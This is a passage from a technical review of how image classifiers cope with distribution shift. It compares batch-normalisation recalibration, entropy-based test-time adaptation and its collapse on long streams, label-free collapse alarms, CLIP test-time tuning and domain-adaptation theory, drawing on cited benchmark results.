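In the example above, the mean moved from 0 to 3 and the standard deviation from 1 to 2, so d² is 9 + 1 = 10 and d is about 3.2. Averaging over the network's layers gives one number for each corruption and severity.

Within a family of corruptions, such as noise or blur, the error rate rose almost linearly with this distance. ImageNet-C has 15 test corruptions and four more for tuning, one from each family. Schneider and colleagues used labels to fit a line to the five severities of each tuning corruption, then predicted the error rates on the family's other corruptions from distance alone. The table gives the actual and predicted error rates, with the average absolute prediction error in percentage points in brackets. The bracketed figure can exceed the difference between the two rates because overestimates and underestimates partly cancel when the rates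 are averaged.

| Family | Stored statistics | Recalibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 73.3%, predicted 69.7% (5.8) | 58.4%, predicted 55.0% (4.1) |
| Digital | 54.4%, predicted 52.0% (7.0) | 41.5%, predicted 39.8% (4.1) |
| Blur | 64.9%, predicted 54.5% (11.0) | 55.7%, predicted 53.3% (5.7) |
| Weather | 53.9%, predicted 42.9% (11.2) | 43.8%, predicted 36.2% (7.8) |

All eight average predictions of error were too low, so an engineer should expect more errors than such a line predicts. The method is better suited to detecting that a camera is getting worse than to certifying a model's accuracy. It also requires labelled examples of a related distortion at several strengths, and it would miss a change in which answers are correct.

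### Effects on confidence

Networks tend to remain confident when corruption makes them wrong, and Nado and colleagues tested whether recalibration reduces this overconfidence. One of their measures was the expected calibration error, which groups predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across bins, weighted by the number of predictions in each. A network that is 80% confident in every answer but right only 60% of the time has a calibration error of 0.2.

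On corrupted images, re-estimating the normalisation statistics improved both accuracy and calibration, and 100 images gave nearly all of the benefit. Nado and colleagues' ResNet-50 reached a mean corruption error (mCE) of 60.3 on ImageNet-C. The method also slowed the decline in performance when predicting ad clicks from corrupted data.

On natural shifts, accuracy and calibration did not always improve together. Re-estimating the statistics lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-V2 from 62.0% to 58.3% but improved its calibration error from 0.085 to 0.065. The Brier score, which measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the right answers, got worse. When the predictions of ten networks were averaged, re-estimation made both accuracy and calibration error worse. Schneider and colleagues found no lasting loss on ImageNet-V2 with large batches, so small batches may have caused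 some of the drop that Nado and colleagues saw. New statistics did not improve accuracy in either study, as one would expect if ImageNet-V2 differs from ImageNet mainly in which photographs people selected.

Calibration error can also improve while a model remains almost always wrong. On ImageNet-A, the calibration error of a DenseNet-121, another convolutional network, fell from 0.41 to 0.29, while its accuracy rose only from 1.80% to 1.87%. Its lower confidence could help a system that passes uncertain cases to a person, provided someone sets the confidence threshold again after the recalibration.

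### Shifts that new statistics do not correct

Recalibration assumes that the images in a batch share the same distortion. Schneider and colleagues tested this by shuffling ImageNet-C so that each batch mixed corruptions and severities. They also compared recalibration with two ways of building a ResNet-50 without batch normalisation. Group normalisation computes its statistics over groups of features within each image. Fixup sets the initial weights so that the network can train without any normalisation. The first row gives the mCE, and the other rows give the error rate.

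| Test | Stored statistics | Recalibrated | Group normalisation | Fixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C, one corruption at a time | 76.7 | 62.2 | 72.4 | 72.0 |
| ImageNet-C, shuffled | 61.1% | 60.9% | 57.3% | 56.8% |
| ImageNet-R | 63.8% | 59.9% | 61.2% | 65.0% |
| ObjectNet | 78.2% | 76.0% | 70.8% | 71.5% |

Shuffling removed almost all of the gain, because one mean and variance cannot suit fog, noise and blur at once. The same problem limits recalibration on ObjectNet, where backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints vary between photographs. The networks without batch normalisation did better than the recalibrated network on both tests, but worse when all the images shared one corruption. Schneider and colleagues suggest that corruption shifts the features in those networks too, but that the shift is harder to correct because the networks have no stored statistics to replace.

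Nado and colleagues did find that re-estimated statistics gave better calibration than stored ones when they mixed as many as 19 corruption types. The two findings are compatible because a network can become less overconfident without getting more answers right.

The method fails on ImageNet-A for a different reason. A ResNet-50's error stayed above 99% no matter how many images were used. Schneider and colleagues conclude that the main problem is the features the network learned to rely on. Benz and colleagues found that recalibration also made networks less robust to adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to cause a mistake.

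Recalibrating on a batch with too few classes can cause errors even if the images are undistorted. Suppose a feature that responds to dogs has mean 0 over all images and a value of about 3 for dogs. In a batch of dogs, the new mean is about 3, so normalisation brings every dog's value down to about 0, and the classifier can no longer use the feature to recognise them. Schneider and colleagues advise shuffling test images for this reason, since test software usually reads them in a fixed order, which may be class by class. In deployment, shuffling works only if the system can wait for a varied sample. Benz and colleagues found that different batches of ordinary photographs had similar statistics, but those batches presumably contained many classes, so the result does not show how much a one-class batch would reduce accuracy.

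Recalibration can also fail when the deployment images differ in style or origin. You, Li and Zhao (2021), in *Test-Time Batch Statistics Calibration for Covariate Shift*, trained networks on all but one part of each of several image collections and tested them on the part left out. Replacing the stored statistics while keeping the trained weights lowered average accuracy from 77.2% to 57.9% on VLCS, which combines four photograph collections; from 85.3% to 83.7% on PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches; and from 66.5% to 63.9% on Office-Home, a collection of images of everyday objects.

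You et al. attribute the loss to a mismatch between the new statistics and weights learned with the old ones. To support this, they trained a new classifier on labelled deployment features, and it made fewer errors with the new statistics than with the stored ones on every task they compared. Recalibration therefore made the features easier to classify, but not with the original classifier. An engineer who has labels could recalibrate first and then retrain the classifier, much as in FixRes.

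Without labels, You and colleagues keep most of the stored values, giving them a fixed weight of 0.9 for classification and 0.7 for segmentation, whatever the batch size. For a batch of 64, a weight of 0.9 corresponds to N = 576 in Schneider and colleagues' formula, far above the N = 0 that Schneider and colleagues recommend for batches of 100 or more. The two recommendations come from different shifts, one uniform distortion in ImageNet-C and a change of style or source in the other collections. If even a small labelled sample is available, using it to choose the weight is safer than copying either recommendation. The fixed weight worked well for a network trained on computer-game street scenes and then used to segment real ones, raising its score from 28.4% to 43.9% without further training.

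Pretraining on very large datasets can remove the benefit of recalibration. For a ResNeXt-101 trained only on ImageNet, recalibration lowered the mCE from 66.6 to 56.7. For the same architecture pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, the mCE barely changed, from 51.7 to 51.6, and for a larger version it rose from 45.7 to 47.3. Nado and colleagues also found that recalibration worsened the results of an EfficientNet trained on 300 million additional images. They suggest that the extra images included many similar to the corrupted ones, so the stored statistics were better than estimates from a small batch.

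### Networks without stored statistics

Most of this evidence dates from 2016 to 2021 and concerns convolutional networks trained on ImageNet or smaller collections. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025) still includes the versions by Nado and colleagues and by Schneider and colleagues among its baselines. But many current image models are transformers, which usually have layer normalisation instead of batch normalisation.

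Layer normalisation computes a mean and variance from each input, typically over the features of one patch or token, in both training and use. It stores no averages, so there are no statistics to re-estimate. It does have a learned scale and offset for each feature, like γ and β in batch normalisation. Adjusting these requires gradient steps on some objective, which is a different method from re-estimating statistics and has its own risks, though papers often describe both as adapting the normalisation layers.

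Recent work on models that connect images and text uses this second repair. *Mint* (2025) analyses how training only the layer normalisation parameters can push the features of different predicted classes further apart. *When Can Test-Time Adaptation Help Zero-Shot CT Vision-Language Models?* (2026) describes a method that adjusts the scale and offset in selected layers for each medical scan, then resets them so that one patient's scan cannot affect the next prediction.

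The gains from such small changes can be modest. In *Uniformity First* (2025), training only the layer normalisation parameters raised a model's average accuracy on 15 corruption tests from 23.1% to 23.9%. Training small matrices added to the frozen weights (LoRA) raised it to 27.1%. The objective also matters, because LoRA with a rival method's objective reduced accuracy to 2.2%.

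## Updating the model on unlabelled inputs while it runs

Recalibration replaces a network's stored statistics but does not change its weights. Test-time adaptation also changes weights, by taking gradient steps on the unlabelled inputs that the model is classifying. Because there are no labels, those steps have to minimise a loss computed from the inputs and predictions alone. Such updates have lowered error on corrupted images by about 6 points more than recalibration did, but updates of this kind have also brought accuracy close to zero on long streams.

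### Lowering the entropy of the predictions

Tent minimises the entropy of the model's predictions. If the model gives class c the probability p_c, the entropy is

H = − Σ p_c ln p_c

summed over the classes. It is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes have the same. *Tent* justifies this choice with corrupted CIFAR-100 images, on which predictions with lower entropy were more often right.

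The method works as follows:

1. Freeze every weight except the scale γ and offset β of each normalisation layer, which together make up less than 1% of the parameters. Discard the stored means and variances.
2. Run a batch of inputs through the network, normalising with the batch's own statistics, and return the predictions.
3. Compute the average entropy of those predictions and its gradient with respect to every γ and β.
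4. Take one small step that lowers the entropy. The new values apply from the next batch onwards.

An implementation should subtract the gradient in step 4. One of the paper's diagrams adds it, which would raise the entropy.

Suppose a network that sorts cats from dogs gives a picture 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for dog. The entropy of this prediction is −0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3, or about 0.61. An update that moves the prediction to 0.8 and 0.2 lowers the entropy to about 0.50, whether the picture shows a cat or a dog. The probability of the right answer rises from 0.7 to 0.8 if it is a cat, but falls from 0.3 to 0.2 if it is a dog.

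Tent can still correct mistakes, because all the pictures in a batch share the same γ and β. If most predictions are right, an adjustment that makes them more confident may also correct a borderline mistake. The method therefore requires a model that is already right often enough.

On ImageNet-C, a ResNet-50 had an error rate of 49.9% with new statistics alone and 44.0% with Tent. The table gives error rates for some smaller tests. MNIST contains handwritten digits, MNIST-M is a colour version of it, and SVHN contains photographed house numbers.

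| Source data → deployment data | Unchanged | New statistics | Tent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → heaviest corruption | 40.8% | 17.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-100 → heaviest corruption | 67.2% | 42.6% | 37.3% |
| SVHN → MNIST | 18.2% | 15.7% | 10.0% |
| SVHN → MNIST-M | 39.7% | 39.7% | 37.0% |
| MNIST → SVHN | 71.3% | not given | 79.8% |

In the first two rows, most of the gain comes from the new statistics. In the last row, the network starts out wrong on 71% of the images, so making it more confident mostly reinforces its mistakes. Two domain adaptation methods that trained on labelled source images and unlabelled deployment images together lowered that error to 45.5% and 38.7%. Such methods are worth considering for a shift this large if the source data is still available.

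### Training on a side task

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, used a task that comes with its own answers. Their software turns an image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and the network has to predict the angle. The network has shared early layers and two branches, one for rotation and one for the real classes, and its developers train both branches together from the start. For each new image in use, the software then

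1. makes a batch of randomly cropped and flipped copies,
2. rotates them and has the rotation branch predict the angles,
3. adjusts the shared layers to reduce the error on the angles, in ten gradient steps,
4. classifies the image with the adjusted layers and the unchanged main branch, and
5. restores the original weights.

An online version takes one gradient step per image and keeps the updated weights for the next image. Neither version works on a downloaded classifier that has no rotation branch, whereas Tent does.

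A step of size η that reduces the side task's loss changes the main task's loss by roughly

−η × (∇L_main · ∇L_side)

The main loss therefore falls if the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, which makes their dot product positive. Sun and colleagues proved this for smooth, convex losses and small enough steps. Because neural network losses are not convex, Sun and colleagues also measured the dot product on 75 corrupted versions of the CIFAR-10 test set and found a correlation of 0.93 with the improvement in error. Computing the main gradient requires labels, so an engineer can check this condition in advance on labelled examples of a similar shift, but not on live inputs.

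Adaptation can fail to improve accuracy when the side task is uninformative. On video frames from seven CIFAR-10 classes, accuracy rose from 66.7% to 77.8% on ships and from 15.5% to 21.6% on dogs, but stayed at 70.2% on aeroplanes. Most of the aeroplane frames had black bars at the sides, which reveal the rotation, and even a person often can't tell which way up a picture of an aeroplane in open sky is.

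The gains on subtler shifts were small. On CIFAR-10.1, a new test set of 2,000 images collected by the same method as the original, error fell from 16.7% to 15.9%, which is 16 fewer mistakes. On corrupted ImageNet photographs, the online version was still improving after 50,000 images.

### Collapse to one class

A network that labels every image a dog with complete certainty has an entropy of zero, the lowest possible value. Tent's objective therefore has a useless solution, and only small steps and varied inputs keep the network away from it. In *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025) deliberately made a network collapse this way by raising the learning rate to 0.1, 400 times the rate *Tent* used on ImageNet. After a few steps, the network gave every image the same class.

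As in recalibration, small batches give noisy statistics, which is why Sun and colleagues used group normalisation instead of batch normalisation. An engineer who uses smaller batches to save memory should also lower the learning rate by the same factor, as the experiments in *Tent* did. Class order also matters, because a batch of only dogs distorts the new statistics and lets the network lower its entropy on every image by favouring "dog", which makes it more likely to misclassify the next cat. Both papers report results on shuffled test images, so neither shows how its method would perform on an hour of video of one dog.

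In *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that this dependence on earlier batches makes it very hard to choose learning rates and other settings. They also found that the benefit of adaptation varies greatly with the quality of the original model, and that existing methods fail on some kinds of shift even with the best settings.

A method can also look stable for hundreds of thousands of images before it fails. In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) built streams of 7.5 million images, ten times as long as the usual test. Each image has two corruptions, and along the stream one fades in as the other fades out. They adjusted the corruption strengths to keep an unadapted ResNet-50's accuracy at about 34% on the easy streams, 17% on the medium ones and 2% on the hard ones. They say an adapted network has collapsed when it scores below the unadapted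 one.

These are average accuracies over whole streams:

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| New statistics for each batch | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| CoTTA | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| ETA | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

ETA scored 43.8% on the older, shorter test and showed no problems there. Someone who tested it on only 750,000 images would have approved a method that later failed almost completely. Recomputing the statistics for each batch cannot accumulate such errors, because nothing carries over to the next batch. This approach beat six of the seven earlier methods that also update weights, averaged over all the benchmarks in the study.

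### Resetting, filtering and limiting the change

RDumb, the method that gives the paper its title, uses ETA's updates and restores the original weights after every 1,000 batches of 64 images. The last rows of the table therefore nearly isolate the effect of resetting, which raised accuracy on the medium streams from 1.1% to 38.9%. With a ResNet-50, RDumb had the best average on every benchmark. With other networks, EATA sometimes led by a few tenths of a point. But with a vision transformer on the medium streams, EATA scored 38.5%, compared with 42.0% for the unadapted network and 50.2% for RDumb.

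Between resets, ETA updates the model only on selected images. It skips images whose predictions have entropy above 0.4 × ln 1000, or about 2.76, because updating on high-entropy inputs can lower accuracy, according to the survey *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time*. It also skips images whose predicted probabilities resemble the running average of earlier predictions, so that a common class cannot dominate the updates. Of the remaining images, it gives more weight to those with the most confident predictions.

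Some other safeguards limit how far the weights can move. EATA penalises distance from the original weights, and CoTTA restores 0.1% of the weights at every step. SAR, described in *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023), optimises for weights in a flat region, where small changes barely affect the entropy. SLR, another method in the RDumb comparison, rewards predictions spread evenly over the classes. That should discourage collapse to one class, but SLR still collapsed, as did CoTTA, and the reward would push the model in the wrong direction if one class really had become more common.

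*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) points out that accuracy drops sharply after each periodic reset, because the model has to adapt again from the beginning, and that no single reset interval is likely to suit every stream. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) proposes resetting only when collapse looks likely. Its method compares a concentration score with the score's long-run average. When the two differ, it resets part of the network, with more layers reset when the difference is larger.

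Every safeguard adds settings that are hard to choose without labels. *Better Practices for Domain Adaptation* (2023) tested several rules for choosing settings without them. On Office-Home, where the shift is between styles such as clip art and photographs, even the best possible settings beat the baseline by only 2% to 3%, and the rules did not select the unadapted model when adaptation was harmful. Leaving the weights unchanged is a serious option for style shifts like this.

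### Models that match images with text

Recent work has moved to models such as CLIP, which compares an image with short captions ("a photo of a dog") and picks the class whose caption fits best. Test-time prompt tuning (TPT), an early method, makes many altered copies of one image, keeps those with confident predictions, and adjusts a few learned tokens in the captions to lower the entropy of the average prediction across these copies. It resets the tokens before the next image.

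Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress?*, ran 15 methods in one codebase on 15 datasets. Eight of the methods start afresh with each image, and seven carry information forward. On ten collections of finely divided classes, a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder averaged 55.8% unadapted and 57.8% with TPT. None of the later methods that start afresh did better than TPT, and the best one that carries information forward, ECALP, reached 59.4%. (The paper's text gives 55.7% for TPT, but its table gives 57.8%, and the lower figure would mean that TPT did not help at all.)

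The gains depended on the model. SigLIP resembles CLIP but was trained with a different loss. Of the seven methods tested on it, only TPT raised average accuracy over the ten collections, by 0.2 points, while RLCF lowered it by 5 points. On ImageNet-A, however, a method called ZERO raised SigLIP's accuracy from 45.1% to 61.8%. Sheng and colleagues also warn that gains in accuracy often came with lower trustworthiness, which for them covers calibration and resistance to adversarial images.

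Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?*, compared more than 20 methods on a larger CLIP model. The table gives the accuracy of five. TPS shifts the vectors that represent the classes, and BATCLIP adjusts normalisation or encoder weights. ECALP stores features from earlier images and passes labels between similar images. ZERO leaves the model unchanged and takes a vote among its most confident predictions on altered copies of the image.

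| Method | ImageNet | Average of four natural shifts | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted CLIP | 66.72% | 57.20% | 25.51% |
| TPT | 68.85% | 59.91% | 25.55% |
| TPS | 70.29% | 63.01% | 27.43% |
| BATCLIP | 66.92% | 57.46% | 30.91% |
| ECALP | 70.18% | 60.21% | 29.76% |
| ZERO | 68.94% | 60.93% | 22.95% |

No method was best in every column. BATCLIP gained 5.4 points on corrupted images and almost nothing elsewhere, which fits the earlier evidence that adjusting normalisation layers suits a uniform distortion. TPT gained 2.1 points on ordinary ImageNet photographs, 2.7 on the natural shifts and almost nothing on corrupted images. Since TPT helped almost as much without the shift, most of its gain probably comes from better predictions on individual images rather than from correcting the shift. The comparison is imperfect because CLIP was not trained on ImageNet's labels, and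 ordinary ImageNet photographs may also differ from its training data.

Huang and colleagues' other experiments support the same conclusion. Increasing the update steps from 1 to 20 raised TPT from 52.0% to 56.1% but made it take about 15 times as long. With a single step, using more altered copies gained 3.8 points, and keeping only the confident copies gained about 3. Much of the benefit thus comes from processing many copies of the image, and ZERO, which does only that, slightly beat TPT on the natural shifts.

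### Adaptation under a time limit

Most benchmarks hold back the next batch until the model has finished adapting, but a camera in use keeps producing images. In *Tempora*, Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo (2026) tested nine methods with a ResNet-50 on the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C at full severity, with time limits in milliseconds. Methods like Tent return their predictions before they update, so the update hardly delays the current batch but does delay the next one.

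In the strictest test, a batch of 64 images arrived every 39.9 milliseconds, about the time the unadapted network needs to process one. The system lost any batch it was too busy to process. Without a time limit, CMF (last row) had the highest average accuracy, at 49.1%.

| Method | Time per batch | Batches processed | Accuracy on those | Correct share of all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 38.7 ms | 100% | 18.2% | 18.2% |
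| New statistics only (AdaBN) | 41.1 ms | 97.2% | 31.7% | 30.8% |
| Tent | 97.1 ms | 41.2% | 40.3% | 16.6% |
| ETA | 97.7 ms | 41.0% | 45.6% | 18.7% |
| CMF | 160.1 ms | 25.1% | 46.0% | 11.5% |

The last column is the product of the two before it. ETA was far more accurate than AdaBN on the images it processed, but it missed so many batches that it would have needed 75% accuracy to match AdaBN in the last column.

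Sreeram and colleagues repeated the comparison under 16 time limits of three kinds: hard deadlines, a gradual penalty for delay, and a fixed budget of extra computation. CMF was best on 10 of the 15 corruptions without a limit, but it lost 211 of 240 comparisons under the time limits. The rank correlation between the orderings with and without a limit averaged −0.19 under the strictest deadline and 0.97 when batches arrived a quarter as often. Published rankings are therefore a fair guide only for systems with plenty of idle time. The best methods also changed with the hardware, so an engineer has to time the candidates on the machine that will run them.

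One of the nine methods, LAME, did worse than no adaptation in all 240 comparisons. It is designed for streams in which similar inputs arrive together, but *Tempora* shuffles the inputs.

When the budget tests allowed one second of extra computation per corruption, most gradient-based methods had to stop updating after about 20 batches and run with frozen weights. Five of the six then scored 0.1%, which is chance for 1,000 classes, because their running averages came from too few batches to be usable. SHOT-IM, which keeps the source statistics, scored 32.2%. An engineer who switches adaptation off partway through should therefore restore the original model or recompute the stored statistics on a larger sample.

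### An alarm that needs no deployment labels

Collapse often goes unnoticed, because the system continues to return confident answers. Schirmer and colleagues designed an alarm for this case that needs labelled source images but no labels from deployment. It flags an input when the model's uncertainty, 1 minus the highest class probability, is above a threshold. By simple counting,

error rate = share flagged − share flagged but right + share not flagged but wrong

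Only the first term can be measured without labels. The method drops the third and takes the second from labelled source images, which gives

error rate ≥ share flagged in deployment − share flagged but right on source data

In a hypothetical example, if the model flags 5% of source images despite answering correctly, and later flags 45% of deployment images, at least 40% of its answers on the deployment images should be wrong. This bound holds as long as the share of images that are flagged but right rises by no more than the share of deployment images that are wrong but not flagged.

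To run the alarm, an engineer

1. sets aside labelled source images (Schirmer and colleagues used 1,000) and chooses the threshold that best separates right answers from wrong ones,
2. chooses it again after every update, because methods such as Tent make the model more confident about everything,
3. averages the lower bound on the error over the whole stream and subtracts a statistical margin, and
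4. raises the alarm when the result exceeds the error on source data by more than a set tolerance, for example 5 points.

The margin stays valid no matter how often someone checks the result. With the experiments' settings, the chance of a false alarm at any time in the stream was at most 20%, provided the inequality holds.

Schirmer and colleagues tried this with four adaptation methods. The alarm stayed silent on ordinary ImageNet photographs and on satellite images whose slow drift never pushed the error past the tolerance. On photographs with heavy noise, it went off in fewer than 25 steps. It also went off shortly after the deliberate collapse began. It could have missed the collapse, because it relies on the outputs of the failing model. The labelled source images probably help, because a collapsed model misclassifies them too and the new threshold then flags nearly everything.

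The alarm was not sensitive enough for methods that adapt only the final classifier until the researchers replaced uncertainty with the distance from an image's features to the nearest class. It can also be slow, because the error is averaged over the whole stream. If the error is 20% for 900 batches and 80% for the next 100, the average is only 26%. Confirming that the inequality holds for a new shift requires labels from that shift, so the alarm supplements a small labelled sample rather than replacing it.

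### Language models: training on the examples in a prompt

In work on language models, "test-time training" usually means something else. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024) used it on ARC, a collection of puzzles in which a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a rule that the solver has to apply to a new grid. If a puzzle has four example pairs, the software can turn each pair into a practice question, with the other three as examples. It adds altered copies of these questions, trains a small set of extra weights (LoRA) on them all, answers the real question and then discards the weights.

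*Test-Time Warmup for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) puts the improvement on ARC at sixfold. The base model did poorly, so a large multiple was easier to reach. Akyürek and colleagues also note that the puzzles were public and may have been in the model's training data, and that they tuned their settings on 80 of them. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), a report on that year's competition, says this kind of training had become the dominant approach among entries based on language models. One entry used a model with only 0.5 billion parameters.

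The example pairs include answers, so this is fine-tuning on a few labelled examples. It avoids the weakness of Tent, whose updates can reinforce wrong answers. It also suits ARC because every puzzle has a new rule that only worked examples can reveal. A stream of user questions without answers has no comparable training data.

A language model can also score higher without any change to its weights if it generates several answers and a selection step picks one. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) measured how much this step helps five low-cost reasoning models. On programming tasks, choosing the answer by running the public test examples raised the number of correct submissions from 376 to 453 out of 500 and cut the cost by 12% to 49%, depending on the model. When the judging step failed, keeping one of the existing answers recovered 61 submissions at no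 extra cost, so part of the benefit attributed to selection may be ordinary error handling. On mathematics, a model acting as judge got 186 answers right, while a plain vote got 182 and cost 12% to 21% less.

Extra computation of this kind helps with hard problems whether or not the inputs have shifted, so a higher score in deployment does not show that a model has adapted. An engineer can separate the two effects by giving the unadapted model the same computation, for example by voting over several answers, and testing both models on held-out source data and labelled deployment inputs. If adaptation corrects the shift, the adapted model should beat the unadapted one on the deployment inputs, and its lead should shrink or disappear on the source data.

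## What unlabelled data cannot repair or reveal

In the earlier invented flu example, 10% of a clinic's patients have flu in July. Of those, 80% cough, as do 20% of the other patients, so 26% of all patients cough. In January the clinic finds that 44% cough. Flu may have spread to 40% of the patients, or it may still be at 10% while a cold makes 40% of the patients without flu cough. Both explanations give 44%, but the probability that a coughing patient has flu is 73% under the first and 18% under the second.

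A model that receives only the coughs gets the same inputs in both cases, so it has to give the same answers, even though the better guess for a coughing patient is "flu" in the first case and "no flu" in the second. Records of another million untested patients would not show which case applies, but flu tests on 20 coughing patients would, because about 15 would be positive in the first case and about 4 in the second.

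The same reasoning applies to any two deployments with identical inputs. If the right answers differ on a share q of the inputs, every classifier is wrong on each of those inputs in at least one deployment, so its two error rates add up to at least q. No method that uses inputs alone can avoid this, whether it re-estimates statistics, minimises entropy or trains on both datasets at once. Each needs an assumption about how the source and deployment data are related. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) compares domain adaptation to causal inference because success often depends entirely on assumptions about unobservable quantities.

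### What each method assumes

Importance weighting, which goes back to a paper by Shimodaira in 2000, assumes covariate shift. It trains on the source data but multiplies the loss on each example by

w(x) = p(x) in deployment / p(x) in the source data

Suppose night photographs make up 10% of the source data and 50% of the deployment data. Each night photograph gets a weight of 5 and each day photograph a weight of 0.56. If a model misclassifies 30% of night photographs and 5% of day photographs, its unweighted source error is 7.5%. Its weighted source error is 17.5%, which is its error in deployment. Engineers usually estimate the weights by training a second classifier to tell source inputs from deployment inputs.

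The weights are correct only if the right answer for each input has stayed the same, and they can't make up for inputs that the source data lack. Uneven weights also make estimates less precise. In the example, estimates from 1,000 weighted photographs are about as precise as those from 360 unweighted ones.

Under label shift, an engineer can correct the class proportions instead, as Lipton and colleagues did in 2018. At the clinic, if q is the unknown share of patients with flu in January,

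0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.44

so q is 0.40. With more classes, there is one such equation per class, and the coefficients come from the model's mistakes on held-out source data. The engineer then multiplies each predicted probability by the new proportion of its class divided by the old one, and rescales the results to add up to 1. This raises a coughing patient's probability of flu from 31% to the correct 73%.

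If a cold is the real cause, the same calculation still gives 40%, four times the true rate, and the mistake can't be detected from the data. *RLSbench* (Garg, Erickson and colleagues, 2023) gives a real example from the COVID-19 epidemic, when the share of positive patients changed at the same time as treatments, the ages of the infected and the virus itself. As a result, the patients within each class changed too.

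A third group of methods tries to make the source and deployment features look alike. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021) tested two classic ones, CORAL and DANN, in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*. CORAL adds a training penalty for differences between the two sets of features in their means and covariances. Because covariances describe how features vary together, CORAL matches more than AdaBN, which matches each feature separately. DANN trains a second classifier to tell source features from deployment features, and trains the feature layers to make that classifier fail. Both methods assume, but do not test, that once the features match, the same feature values call for the same answer in both datasets.

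Self-training instead uses the model's own predictions on deployment inputs as training labels. Like Tent, it needs a model that is already right most of the time.

### The Ben-David bound

Many matching methods start from a bound that Ben-David and colleagues proved in 2007. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, restate it for problems with two classes. Leaving out a term for sampling error, it is

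deployment error ≤ source error + d + λ

The distance d depends on the family of classifiers the engineer is choosing from. Two of them might disagree on 5% of source inputs and 20% of deployment inputs, a gap of 15 points. d is the largest such gap for any pair. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source error and deployment error that any single classifier in the family can reach.

The proof takes three steps. Let h be the classifier in use and g the one that reaches λ.

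1. Wherever h is wrong in deployment, either g is wrong too or the two disagree. So h's deployment error is at most g's deployment error plus their rate of disagreement in deployment.
2. That rate of disagreement is at most d higher than their rate of disagreement on source inputs.
3. On source inputs, h and g can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so that rate is at most the sum of their source errors.

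Adding these up gives the bound. (The version that Zhao and colleagues print halves d, which is correct only under an older definition that makes d twice as large.)

An engineer can measure the source error with source labels and estimate d from unlabelled inputs, but estimating λ requires deployment labels. Methods like DANN reduce the source error and d, and rely on λ staying small.

### How matching features can raise the error

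Zhao and colleagues constructed a case where it does not stay small. The source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the correct label is 1 above −½ and 0 below. The deployment inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the correct label is 1 below 1½ and 0 above. A single classifier that outputs 1 between −½ and 1½ and 0 elsewhere is correct on both sets of inputs.

Adding 1 to every negative input and subtracting 1 from every positive one matches the features. Both datasets are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, so d is 0. But the correct label above ½ is now 1 for source inputs and 0 for deployment inputs, and below ½ the labels are reversed. At every point, any classifier is wrong on exactly one of the two datasets, so its two error rates add up to 100%. Matching has therefore raised λ from 0 to 1, and a classifier with no source error would get every deployment input wrong.

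A difference in class proportions causes a milder version of this problem. Suppose positives make up 50% of the source data and 90% of the deployment data, and a method makes the feature distributions of the two identical. The classifier then labels the same share r of inputs positive in both. Its error rate is at least |r − 0.5| on the source data and |0.9 − r| on the deployment data, so the two error rates add up to at least 0.4. If it makes no mistakes on the source data, it gets at least 40% of the deployment data wrong, while always predicting "positive" would get only 10% wrong.

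Zhao and colleagues also proved a lower limit on the sum of the two errors that covers imperfectly matched features. Here it gives only about 7%, compared with 40% from direct counting. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes from the same kind of limit that algorithms which match features and minimise source error are "fundamentally flawed" when class proportions differ. Weighting source positives by 1.8 and negatives by 0.2 before matching would remove the 40% floor, because positives would then make up 90% of both datasets. But the engineer would first have to estimate the 90% without labels, as the clinic tried to do.

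Experiments with real digit images fit this argument. Zhao and colleagues trained DANN on pairs drawn from three digit datasets with different class proportions. Deployment accuracy rose for fewer than ten iterations and then gradually declined, while accuracy on the source training data kept improving. An engineer who watched only source accuracy would have kept training after deployment accuracy had peaked.

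### How often the methods beat ordinary training

WILDS is a collection of datasets with distribution shifts from real applications. Sagawa and colleagues added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight of its ten datasets and compared seven methods with ordinary training on labelled source data. Not every method suits every dataset, so they tested 35 combinations. Only five scored higher than ordinary training on the shifted test data, and one of those gains, 0.3 points on online comments, was well within the variation between runs.

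The other four came from two methods on two datasets. Noisy Student is a form of self-training that fully trains one model, then uses its predictions as labels for the next. SwAV first learns features from the unlabelled images by grouping similar ones, then trains on the source labels. The table shows scores on shifted data for four image datasets. Its last column is for ordinary training with true labels for the additional examples.

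| Task and measure | Ordinary training | CORAL | DANN | Noisy Student | SwAV | With true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17: tumours at a new hospital, accuracy | 82.0% | 77.9% | 68.4% | 86.7% | 91.4% | not given |
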